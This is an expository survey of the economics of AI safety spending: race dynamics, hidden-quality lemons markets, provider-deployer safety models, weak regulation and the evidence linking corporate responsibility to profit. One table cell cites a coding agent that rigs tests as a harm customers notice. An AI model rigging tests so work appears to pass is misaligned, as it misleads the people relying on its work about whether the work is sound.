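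One company's restraint may achieve little. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much as before from going faster. Even a binding American rule would not cover the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

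### Whether outside funding adds to safety

Charities pay for some AI safety research, and critics within the field worry that part of this money replaces what companies would have spent anyway. They assume that a company will invest in safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose a company reaches that point at $100 million. If a charity then pays for $10 million of research that the company would have done itself, the company can cut its safety spending to $90 million and use the rest to build stronger models. Total safety spending stays the same, and the AI race may speed up slightly.

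The argument is weaker for work that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as ways to verify an international treaty or research into controlling much more powerful systems. Even where safety research overlaps with work that companies would fund, researchers who care about catastrophic risk may do it better than a company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassing failures. The argument also assumes that safety pays up to a point, since the company in the example would spend $100 million out of self-interest.

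Better safeguards can also make managers feel secure enough to release a more dangerous model, or to release a model sooner, which could cancel some or all of the safety benefit. Some critics add that preventing small accidents removes warnings that might have led governments to act. But allowing those accidents would mean accepting harm to people for a political response that might never come.

These arguments all rest on simple models of how companies behave. To test the displacement argument, researchers would need detailed company budgets showing whether developers spent less on particular kinds of safety research after charities began to fund them.

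## The view that it depends on who is harmed and who can tell

The two views above can both be right because one describes safety improvements that customers notice, such as those in InstructGPT, and the other describes safeguards that mostly protect people other than the customers.

On a third view, a market rewards safety when two conditions hold. The harm must fall on someone who deals with the company, usually a customer, because that person can respond by leaving. That person must also be able to tell a safe product from a dangerous one, either before buying it or soon afterwards. If customers can't tell the difference, they have no reason to pay more for the safer product.

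### Why hidden quality earns too little

The second condition comes from the economist George Akerlof, who explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why good used cars can disappear from the market. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. The buyer doesn't, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price.

Suppose the cars in a town are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone could see the quality of each car, buyers with enough money would buy them all. But if buyers can't see it, the average car is worth less to them than the price. At $2,000, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth only $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only $1,125 to a buyer.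 At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

An owner who repairs a car before selling it slightly raises the average quality of used cars, which mainly benefits other sellers. An AI developer that pays for protections its customers can't check is in a similar position. If two developers both promise a bank that their models won't leak confidential data, and only one has done the work, the bank will offer both the same price, or it may decide not to use AI for the job. Akerlof counted the loss of honest sellers' business as part of the cost of dishonesty.

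A bank can test a model for longer than a buyer can usually test a used car, but serious failures may still be too rare to show up. Suppose one model leaks data once in 10,000 conversations and another once in 100,000. In a trial of 1,000 conversations, the first has a 90 percent chance of leaking nothing and the second a 99 percent chance. The bank would learn far more about how well the two models write than about how often they leak data.

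Akerlof described several institutions that help buyers in such markets, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Independent audits could help buyers of AI in the same way. Anyone who can reliably judge quality and vouch for it can also make money, as a good used-car dealer does.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or pass it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants each system's accuracy score helped them avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the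 number of poor systems.

One group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which was enough to identify the good systems. They still delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and did about 20 percent worse than if they had delegated every decision. People may therefore fail to reward quality even when they can see it. The experiment also left out sellers, so it doesn't show whether a developer would earn enough from disclosure to pay for a better system.

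### A provider and the companies that use its model

Many people use AI through a company that has built a product on another company's model. Tsoy models safety spending when one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider bears none of these losses.

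The companies act in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. The provider and each agency bargain over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how many bookings to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider knows that agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. This gives it a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents.

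Before the provider's fee, each booking costs an agency

*c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β*

The fraction is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. It falls as a power of the amount of safety data, a pattern researchers have found in the errors of many AI models. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Agency's cost per booking | to be calculated |
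| *a* | Cost with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that training can't prevent | $10 |
| *b* | How much preventable accidents cost the agency | $4 |
| *k* | Safety examples the agency collects | 300 |
| *n* | Safety examples the provider collects | 9,999 |
| *ρ* (rho) | How well the provider's examples suit the agency's work, between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| *β* (beta) | How quickly accidents fall as data grows | 0.5 |

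The 1 added to *n* stands for the safety the model has before any extra training. With *ρ* at 0.5, the provider's data count as the square root of 10,000, or 100 examples. The agency's own 300 bring the total to 400, and the square root of 400 is 20. Preventable accidents therefore cost $4 divided by 20, or 20 cents per booking, which makes *c* $10.20.

Without its own examples, the agency would lose 40 cents per booking to these accidents. The provider would need about 160,000 examples to match the effect of the agency's 300, because the agency's examples come from its own customers. Each further improvement also takes more examples. To cut the loss from 20 cents per booking to 10, the agency would need 1,500 examples of its own instead of 300.

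### What competition does to safety spending

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose five agencies each sell about 22,700 bookings, a safety example costs an agency $8, and the similarity of their services is 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each agency would choose to collect 300 examples. If all five acted together to maximise total profit, and the provider's data stayed the same, they would collect only 68 each, and preventable accidents would cost 31 cents per booking instead of 20.

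The difference arises because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but mostly a transfer within the industry. Competition therefore has the opposite effect here from the one in the race models. Tsoy's agencies gain no time by being careless, and they pay for their own accidents.

But adding competitors doesn't always raise safety spending. With more agencies in the market, each sells fewer bookings, so it gains less from making them safer.

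The provider may spend too little. Suppose its examples cost 10 cents each, and it charges each agency a flat fee equal to half of what the agency gains from the model. If it collected about 40,000 examples instead of 10,000, they would replace 200 of each agency's own examples instead of 100, saving each agency another $800. The five agencies would save $4,000 in total, and the extra data would cost the provider $3,000, so the industry would be $1,000 better off. But the provider would recover only $2,000 in higher fees and lose $1,000, so it doesn't collect the data.

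In this case the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the chatbots more dangerous, because the agencies make up the difference. When firms do no safety training of their own, the provider's spending alone determines how safe the product is, and that spending may be above or below the level that maximises industry profit.

That level is a poor guide to what society needs. Tsoy's main benchmarks are industry profit and a broader measure that adds customers' gains from the product. Neither directly counts the harm accidents do to people, so a firm can exceed both and still be too careless.

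The results also depend on firms bearing the cost of their accidents. Suppose seven eighths of that cost falls on strangers, or on customers who never trace it to the chatbot, so that *b* drops from $4 to 50 cents. The agencies would then stop collecting safety examples. The full cost of preventable accidents would double from 20 to 40 cents per booking, of which the agencies would pay only 5 cents.

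### What the model leaves out

Tsoy argues that adding rival AI providers would reduce their fees but not their safety spending, provided that firms find it costly to switch providers. His model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that AI lowers costs too little for one firm to drive the others out of business. No provider in the model gains by releasing first, so the model can't show whether a race between frontier developers would make them less careful.

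An appendix covers the case where the provider is liable for accidents too. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability, on top of what the agencies already bear, encourages safety spending by making each preventable accident more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. Spending rises if training can prevent most of the accidents the new liability covers, but may fall otherwise.

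### Minimum safety rules

A government could instead require the finished chatbots to meet a minimum standard. In Tsoy's model, this has an effect only if the standard is higher than what the agencies already achieve. It then makes the product safer but can reduce profit. If the five agencies had to reach the equivalent of 600 examples instead of 400, each would spend another $1,600 but save less than $850 in accident costs. If the standard were very strict, agencies might stop using the AI model.

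A rule for the provider could raise industry profit by shifting training to the provider, which can do it more cheaply than its customers. Requiring 40,000 training examples would save the industry the $1,000 in the case above, though the provider would lose money. The chatbots would be no safer, because the agencies would cut back on their own training. Safety would improve only if the rule required more than about 160,000 examples. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout.

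Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring conclusion about weak rules. In the simplest version of their model, a general developer builds an AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it contributes.

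The table shows what happens if they split the revenue evenly and a final safety level of 1 brings in revenue of 1.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

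The rule in the second row requires slightly less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. But it guarantees that the specialist will bring the product up to 0.49, so the developer can stop investing and still collect half the revenue. The specialist complies because a tiny profit is better than none. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that if restaurants alone had to inspect every ingredient, their suppliers might similarly relax their own checks.

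The rules in the third row double the level of safety and leave both companies richer. Neither company would contribute 0.5 voluntarily, because each would prefer to let the other do more. The rules let each company rely on the other to contribute, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy found no such backfiring and attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions. His agencies aim for a fixed level of safety and make up whatever the provider leaves undone, so a rule that requires less than that level gives the provider no new opportunity. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, and only a rule can force it to cover for the developer. Nobody has measured which description fits real AI companies better. Both models suggest that a rule's effect depends on which company it covers and how strict it is.

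### When only large companies face scrutiny

People may also notice failures at some companies more than at others. In *Safety versus performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025) model an established AI company and a newcomer with less training data. Each company trains a simple statistical model partly on the best-performing answers and partly on the safest ones. A company that falls below its safety standard damages its reputation. The established company faces a stricter standard because it has more users and because regulations often single out models that took the most resources to train.

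Training on the safest answers reduces performance, so beyond a certain point the established company can't improve much by collecting more data. A newcomer with a looser safety standard can therefore overtake it with a limited amount of data. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example based on how quickly language models improve with data. At first, the newcomer needs roughly as much data as its rival. In a middle range, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs no more data even if its rival keeps collecting it.

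In this model, safety can't attract customers because they choose the AI system that performs best, so a company gains nothing by exceeding its safety standard. The model also relies on an untested assumption that large companies suffer more from safety failures. If that is right, public scrutiny could make a well-known company more careful while giving a careless, little-known one a chance to take its customers. The little-known company's advantage shrinks when safety and performance improve together, as they partly did in InstructGPT.

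### Where safety should pay

A company can have good reasons for caution without bearing all the harm it causes, because it doesn't receive all the benefits of its product either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show this for a single company deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. Suppose a safe system would earn the company $100 million and give its customers $200 million of benefit beyond what they pay. The company would choose the best release date for society if it bore a third of any harm, and would be too eager to release if it bore less.

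Competition can upset this balance by making a company release too early, as in the race models. It can also make a company wait too long, hoping that its rival will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

The conditional view makes a different prediction for each combination of who suffers the harm and whether anyone can trace it to the product:

| | Visible harm | Hidden harm |
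|---|---|---|
| **Harm to the buyer** | Safety should pay. Customers will abandon a coding agent that rigs tests once they find the faulty code. | Safety should earn too little, unless an auditor, a guarantee or a trusted brand vouches for it. Few buyers can tell which model is less likely to leak their data. |
| **Harm to outsiders** | Safety should pay only as far as courts, regulators or angry customers make the company bear the cost. An example is a fake sexual image that the victim can trace to a particular image generator. | Safety should not pay. The victim of a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it, and has no business to take elsewhere. |

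Catastrophic risk does not fit the table well. A disaster would harm both buyers and outsiders, and everyone would notice it, but too late for customers to choose a safer product. Until a disaster happens, the commercial return on preventing one should be similar to the return on preventing hidden harm to outsiders.

Evidence could contradict these predictions. Customers might pay extra for safeguards that protect only strangers, or stay with a company after failures that plainly hurt them. Investors might punish a company as heavily for harming outsiders as for harming its customers, and studies of corporate misconduct can test this.

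## Whether responsible companies earn more

Few studies measure what AI companies gain from safety, but many address the broader question of whether corporate social responsibility (CSR) is profitable. CSR is what a company does for society or the environment beyond its legal duties. Since the 1970s, more than 2,000 studies have compared companies' CSR with their financial results, and these studies are the main evidence for the idea that doing good pays.

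The newest synthesis, *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance and firm performance relationship* (2026), combined 152 results from 82 studies. It found that companies with better sustainability records also did better financially, by more than chance would explain. Most earlier syntheses also found a positive link, but a weak one. *Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2019) drew on 344 studies and found an average correlation of 0.07.

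### What the studies measure

A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (neither tendency) to 1 (they rise in step). Its square is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.13, which is typical of this research, therefore accounts for 1.7 percent of the differences in companies' financial performance. The rest goes with other things, such as their products, their industries and luck.

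Researchers usually measure financial performance from a company's accounts or from its share price. A common accounting measure is return on assets, the year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. Vishwanathan and colleagues found nearly the same average correlation with accounting measures (0.07) as with share-price measures (0.06).

Responsibility is harder to measure. Many studies use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which specialist agencies sell to investors. Others use records of what companies did, such as their toxic waste emissions or charitable donations, or ask managers to assess their own companies. The average correlation between responsibility and financial success was 0.05 for outside evaluations such as ESG ratings, 0.08 for records and 0.13 for surveys of managers. Managers who rate their company generously on responsibility may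 do the same on success, which would raise the survey correlation.

A meta-analysis combines such studies into one estimate. The researcher collects every study that meets set criteria, converts the results to a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger studies more weight. Suppose three studies find correlations of 0.30 among 100 companies, 0.10 among 400 and 0.05 among 1,500. The simple average is 0.15, but the average weighted by number of companies is 0.07, because the highest correlation came from the smallest study.

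### From 0.36 to 0.07

The most optimistic figure comes from *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003), which combined 52 studies and concluded that corporate virtue "is likely to pay off". The average correlation between social and financial performance in those studies was 0.18. Orlitzky and colleagues estimated the true correlation at 0.36 after statistical corrections, according to a 2008 summary of their work by the business school TIAS, also titled *Corporate social and financial performance*.

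The gap between the two figures comes mainly from a correction for measurement error. Random errors in either measure hide part of a real link, so the correlation that researchers observe is smaller than the true one:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)*

A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between companies. If error made up half the variation in both responsibility scores and profit figures, the observed correlation would be half the true one. A correction that doubles the correlation therefore implies that the measures are about this unreliable.

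This correction is reasonable if the errors are random. But if raters think better of a company because it is profitable, their errors make the link look stronger than it is, and the correction magnifies the mistake. Orlitzky and colleagues found that profit correlated more strongly with scores based on a company's reputation than with other measures of responsibility. A good reputation may increase profit, or people may admire successful companies. For an investor who chooses companies by their published ratings, the relevant link is also the observed one, not the corrected one.

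Later averages were lower. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an average of 0.13 from a 2007 version of Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh's *Does it Pay to Be Good...And Does it Matter?* (2009). Their own average was 0.07, which should be compared with Orlitzky and colleagues' 0.18 because neither is corrected for errors in measuring responsibility or profit. Part of the fall occurred because surveys of managers supplied 35 percent of the earlier results and only 9 percent of the later ones.

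The link may also have weakened over time, but the evidence is mixed. In Vishwanathan and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.14 in studies published before 1998 and 0.03 in later ones. They suggest that responsible practices became too common to set a company apart, as would happen to safeguards in a successful race to the top. But another large synthesis, described below, found no decline after the mid-1990s.

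The correlation also varies widely around its average of 0.07, depending on the companies and measures studied. Vishwanathan and colleagues estimated that 95 percent of the underlying correlations lie between −0.14 and 0.27. If they follow a bell curve, about a quarter are negative, meaning that the more responsible companies in those cases tended to earn less.

When Vishwanathan and colleagues used results that held other factors constant, such as company size, the average correlation fell to 0.03. Large companies tend to score higher on responsibility and earn slightly more, so some of the simple correlation reflects size.

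### How responsibility might raise profit

Vishwanathan and colleagues also tested four ways responsibility could help a company financially: by improving its reputation, winning support from people who already deal with it, reducing its risks, or making it more innovative. Most of these resemble the benefits an AI developer hopes to get from safety work.

The estimate for each route has two steps. A company that scores one standard deviation higher on responsibility (a standard deviation measures how widely companies spread around the average) scores 0.10 standard deviations higher on reputation. A company that scores one standard deviation higher on reputation performs 0.05 standard deviations better financially. Multiplying the two gives 0.005, the part of the link between responsibility and financial performance that runs through reputation. Lower risk and greater innovation each contribute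 about 0.004, and support from employees, customers, investors and governments contributes 0.002.

Together the four routes explain about 20 percent of this small correlation, so researchers can't say where most of it comes from. Responsibility may help companies earn more in ways that few studies have measured, or something else may make companies both responsible and profitable.

### Why counting positive results misleads

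The largest synthesis, *ESG and Financial Performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015), gives a more encouraging impression. It combined 60 earlier reviews covering about 2,200 studies and reported that roughly 90 percent of the studies found a "nonnegative" relation between ESG criteria and financial performance.

"Nonnegative" includes studies that found no link. Of the 60 reviews, 35 only counted how many studies were positive, negative or neither, a method called vote counting. In those counts, 48 percent of studies were positive, 7 percent were negative, and 45 percent were neutral or mixed. Positive results still far outnumber negative ones, which is some evidence of a positive link, since chance alone should produce about equal numbers of each.

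But the count is a poor measure of how strong the link is, because a study's result depends heavily on its sample size. If the true correlation is only 0.03, a study with 10,000 observations has an 85 percent chance of finding a positive and statistically significant result, meaning one that would rarely occur by chance if there were no link. If the true correlation is 0.13, a study with 100 observations has only about a 25 percent chance of finding one. A vote count would therefore make the weaker link look far better established.

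Friede and colleagues also averaged the correlations and got between 0.11 and 0.17, depending on the method. Those averages are closer to the other syntheses' results than you would expect from the 90 percent figure. Friede worked for Deutsche Asset & Wealth Management, an investment company that supported the study. He and his co-authors declared no conflict of interest, but his employer had a commercial interest in what investors thought of ESG.

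Investors who buy shares in responsible companies may gain nothing even if those companies are more profitable. Among 155 studies of funds and other share portfolios, Friede and colleagues found that only about 16 percent had positive results and 11 percent had negative ones. They attribute this partly to fund fees. Share prices may also already reflect the extra profit, so buyers pay for it in advance. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?*, a review from New York University's Stern School of Business, also separates investors' returns from companies' results, and calls the evidence on companies "robust".

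### Results that never reach a journal

All these averages could be too high if researchers and journals prefer striking results, a problem called publication bias. *CSR and firm profitability* (Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) found signs of it in 7,800 results from 512 studies, with statistically significant results overrepresented. It still found a positive but small link between responsibility and profitability.

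Researchers can detect publication bias by comparing small studies with large ones. If every study were published, small studies would give more scattered results than large ones but the same average. Suppose the true correlation is 0.03 and journals accept only positive, statistically significant results. A study of 100 companies needs a correlation of about 0.20 to be published, so published studies of that size will average about 0.24. A study of 10,000 companies needs only 0.02, so published studies of that size will average about 0.03.

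If equal numbers of each were published, a simple average would be nearly 0.14, more than four times the true value. Researchers can correct for this by drawing a line through the published results and extending it to an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error. Here the line gives about 0.01, which is slightly too low but much closer to the true value.

The 2026 synthesis found no evidence of publication bias, but it included only 152 results, and a test on so few can miss a bias that shows up in 7,800.

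A field's expectations may also influence what its journals publish. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) found that correlations between corporate responsibility and financial performance were on average about half as large in economics, finance and accounting journals as in journals on social issues in management. Economists may be too sceptical, or specialists in business and society too hopeful. The two groups may also study different things.

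### One set of data, 3,200 answers

Honest researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data because they must make dozens of choices about how to analyse it. *Evidence on social and financial performance* (Berchicci and King, 2020) looked at six influential articles in one journal. All six used ratings from the research firm KLD and company accounts from the same supplier, but their conclusions conflicted.

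Berchicci and King listed the choices in those articles, such as whether to account for research spending and whether to use profits or market value. They then tested all 3,200 sensible combinations on about 15,000 yearly records from 2,024 companies. About half of the combinations showed a positive, statistically significant link. With return on assets as the measure, nearly all the rest showed no clear link. With market value, 12 percent showed a significant negative link.

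The choice of comparison affected the findings most. More responsible companies usually did better than other companies. But when the analysis compared each company only with itself in other years, almost every estimate was negative, though most were not statistically significant. A company's results therefore did not tend to improve in the years when its rating rose. The benefits might take longer to appear, or responsible companies might differ from others in some lasting way that also makes them profitable.

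Berchicci and King also warn that meta-analysis can average sound studies together with badly flawed ones. If most studies make the same questionable choice, adding more of them makes the result more precise but not more accurate. Hirsch and colleagues similarly found that results across the wider literature depended on the statistical method and on whether researchers accounted for company size.

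### What a weak link is worth

A weak correlation can still represent a lot of money. Suppose the average company earns a return on assets of 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If responsibility and profit both follow a bell curve, the correlations above would mean:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Share of variation in profit | Chance that a company of above-average responsibility earns an above-average profit | Extra return for one standard deviation more responsibility |
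|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Vishwanathan and colleagues, other factors held constant | 0.1% | 51% | 0.3 points |
| 0.07 | Vishwanathan and colleagues, simple average | 0.5% | 52% | 0.7 points |
| 0.13 | Margolis and colleagues | 1.7% | 54% | 1.3 points |
| 0.18 | Orlitzky and colleagues, observed | 3.2% | 56% | 1.8 points |
| 0.36 | Orlitzky and colleagues, corrected | 13% | 62% | 3.6 points |

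If responsibility and profitability were unrelated, the more responsible of two companies would have a 50 percent chance of being more profitable. A correlation of 0.07 barely changes that chance, so it is almost useless for predicting which company will be more profitable. But for a company with $10 billion of assets, an extra 0.7 percentage points of return on assets would be worth $70 million a year, provided that its responsibility caused the difference.

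Profit is calculated after subtracting what a company spends on responsible practices, so if responsibility had no correlation with profit, and nothing else distorted the comparison, the average company would be recovering that spending. The research is therefore stronger evidence that responsibility doesn't usually ruin companies than that it makes them rich.

### Raters who disagree

These results are only as reliable as the ESG ratings behind them, and rating agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The average correlation between two agencies was 0.54, with a range of 0.38 to 0.71. (An earlier version with five agencies gave 0.61, a figure that MIT Sloan publicised.) Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, have a correlation of 0.99.

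Some companies that one agency placed in its top tenth scored below average with another. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why. Differences in how agencies measured the same thing explained 56 percent of the disagreement. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Differences in what the agencies covered explained 38 percent, and the weight they gave each category explained 6 percent.

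The agencies disagreed even about public facts. Their scores for whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company had a correlation of only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tended to score it higher in every category. If profits contribute to that opinion, they could also raise the company's score for responsibility.

Disagreement on this scale probably makes any real link look weaker than it is, but it is unlikely to hide a large one. If we take 0.54 as the reliability of a single rating and assume profit is measured perfectly, the formula above raises a correlation of 0.07 to about 0.10, and one of 0.13 to about 0.18. These figures are rough because the formula assumes random errors in measuring the same thing, whereas the agencies cover different subjects. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) later argued that the ratings contain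 useful information despite the noise, especially about share returns.

The choice of rating agency can also change a study's conclusion. Academics have used KLD's ratings more than any others, and KLD was one of the two agencies that agreed least with the rest. Berchicci and King tried four ways of combining KLD's scores and found that the method hardly mattered, but all four relied on KLD's view of what makes a company responsible.

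### How much of this resembles AI safety

Only a small part of an ESG rating covers anything like AI safety. The closest of Berg and colleagues' 64 categories is product safety, which all six agencies included in 2014. Four covered privacy and information technology, and three covered systemic risk, which usually means failures that spread through the financial system. Most of the other categories concern matters like executive pay, water use and the make-up of the board, and none covers customers' misuse of a product.

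The agencies also disagreed about how much product safety matters. Berg and colleagues estimated from the final ratings that product safety counted for more than any other category at MSCI and for almost nothing at S&P Global. A company could therefore make its products much safer and see little change in some of its ratings. A study using those ratings would miss any effect of the improvement on the company's profits.

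Vishwanathan and colleagues' results by beneficiary are more useful, because the conditional view predicts that a company will earn more from protecting its customers than from protecting strangers:

| Who benefits | Average correlation with financial performance | With other factors held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Employees | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The local community | 0.08 | 0.03 |
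| The natural environment | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The figures in the second column fall in roughly the order the conditional view predicts, with customers at the top and the environment at the bottom. But the differences are tiny, and the community comes first in the simple averages. Vishwanathan and colleagues did not consider any of the differences important.

The categories are too broad for a fair test. Community work includes charitable gifts, which a company can advertise to its customers, whereas few people would notice a filter that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack. Pollution control is more like such a filter because both mostly protect outsiders. However, the law often makes polluters pay for part of the damage they do, and it may not do the same for AI developers.

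The costs also differ, because caution may delay an AI developer's next product, while recycling water doesn't usually delay a manufacturer's. The 344 studies date from 1978 to 2016, before any company sold the kind of AI model that developers now compete to release.

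## Whether responsibility causes profit or profit pays for responsibility

A company that has a good year may spend some of the money on a charity, a cleaner factory or a safety team. If many companies do this, responsibility and profit will rise together even if responsible conduct never increases profit. This problem is called endogeneity, and it arises when the supposed cause depends on the supposed effect or on a factor the researcher left out. Velte (2022), in *Corporate social responsibility performance, reporting and generalized methods of moments (GMM)*, attributes it to missing factors, measurement errors and two-way causation. He also cites an estimate that almost 90 percent of papers in leading journals deal with it inadequately.

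If safety raises profit, a struggling AI developer should spend more on it. If profit pays for safety instead, spending more would make that developer worse off, and a prosperous developer might cut its safety budget as soon as money ran short.

### Money, management and reputation

The "slack resources" hypothesis is that companies spend more on responsibility when they have money left over after meeting their needs. *The corporate social performance-financial performance link* (Waddock and Graves, 1997) found support for it in KLD's ratings of companies' social performance and company accounts from 1989 to 1991. Companies with better financial results tended to have higher ratings afterwards. But companies with higher ratings also tended to have better financial results afterwards, so Waddock and Graves suggested a "virtuous circle" in which each improves the other.

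A boom offers a cleaner test of whether spare money makes companies more responsible, because it gives them money for reasons that have little to do with how responsible they already are. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) examines the internet boom of the late 1990s, when companies that had been short of money could suddenly raise it. For a time, their responsibility scores rose relative to those of companies that had never been short of money.

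Good management could also produce both responsibility and profit. Managers who plan years ahead, keep careful records and listen to their engineers will probably have fewer accidents and better products, which would make their company safer and richer than its rivals. A badly run company that copied only the safety programme might gain nothing.

Finally, people may think well of a company's conduct because the company is successful. *Fortune* magazine's survey of admired companies asks executives and analysts to score companies on several qualities, including responsibility to the community and the environment. *Removing the Financial Performance Halo* (Brown and Perry, 1994) showed that a company's past financial results strongly influenced its scores. This effect can't explain the whole link between responsibility and profit, because in Vishwanathan and colleagues' synthesis, records of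 what companies did correlated with financial performance slightly more strongly than outside evaluations such as ESG ratings did.

### The missing research budget

The best-known attempt to find a hidden cause concerns spending on research and development. McWilliams and Siegel (2000), in *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance*, argued that companies that invest in research earn more in the long run and tend to score higher on responsibility. According to TIAS's *Caution* (2012), they criticised Waddock and Graves for ignoring this spending and how heavily each company's industry advertises. When McWilliams and Siegel included research spending, the link between responsibility and financial performance disappeared.

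A fairly weak hidden cause can produce a correlation of the usual size. Suppose research spending has a correlation of 0.3 with responsibility and 0.3 with profit, and responsibility has no effect on profit. Responsibility and profit will still have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is more than the average of 0.07 that Vishwanathan and colleagues found.

But when Berchicci and King applied McWilliams and Siegel's approach to more companies and more years, the link remained, and it was one of the strongest of the 3,200 they estimated. Their data help explain why. Companies that spent more on research had only slightly higher responsibility ratings (a correlation of about 0.06 on Waddock and Graves' scale) but a lower return on assets (−0.32), perhaps because research costs money years before it earns any. Leaving out research therefore hid part of the link between responsibility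 and return on assets. Holding research constant raises that correlation from 0.08 to about 0.11. The same adjustment slightly lowers the correlation with market value, from 0.06 to 0.05.

The two analyses also measured responsibility differently. McWilliams and Siegel recorded only whether a company belonged to a share index of responsible companies, while Berchicci and King ranked every company on a scale. Berchicci and King concluded that the effect of research spending "remains unknown".

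Waddock and Graves' result has been only partly replicated. Zhao and Murrell (2016) repeated the analysis with newer data on more companies and found that responsibility was linked to return on assets, but not to measures based on market value. If responsibility created lasting profits, investors should eventually have noticed and paid more for the shares.

### A company compared with itself

Researchers can remove the effects of hidden causes that stay the same over time, even though nobody can list them all. They subtract each company's average rating and average profit from its yearly figures, then check whether its profit is unusually high in years when its rating is unusually high. Economists call this a fixed-effects analysis. If a company has had excellent managers throughout the period, they raise its average profit, so subtracting that average removes their effect.

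This method turned Berchicci and King's estimates negative. In the best-fitting version, a rise of one standard deviation in a company's rating was associated with a return on assets 0.27 percentage points lower the next year. The best-fitting comparison across companies showed a gain of about 0.4 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Garcia-Castro, Ariño and Canela had made a similar argument in *Does Social Performance Really Lead to Financial Performance?* (2010). They pointed out that managers choose how responsible to be based on their own company's circumstances. After accounting for this, the researchers no longer found the positive link that simpler methods had shown.

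Lasting differences between companies, such as the quality of their management, may therefore account for much of the correlation. But this kind of analysis can miss benefits that take years to appear, such as a better reputation.

### Why coming first is not enough

Timing seems to offer a simple way to tell cause from effect, because an effect can't come before its cause. In 42 studies with 119 results, earlier responsibility predicted later financial performance, but earlier financial performance did not predict later responsibility. This is some evidence against the slack resources hypothesis, although Waddock and Graves found that each predicted the other.

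A hidden cause can also increase responsible spending first and profit later. Suppose a company signs a lucrative five-year contract in December and makes a large gift to a hospital in January. Its profits rise over the following year because of the contract, and the gift contributes nothing to them. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, mention this possibility, citing earlier work by Lys, Naughton and Wang. Managers know more about their company's prospects than outsiders do, so generous spending may be a sign that they expect the company to do well.

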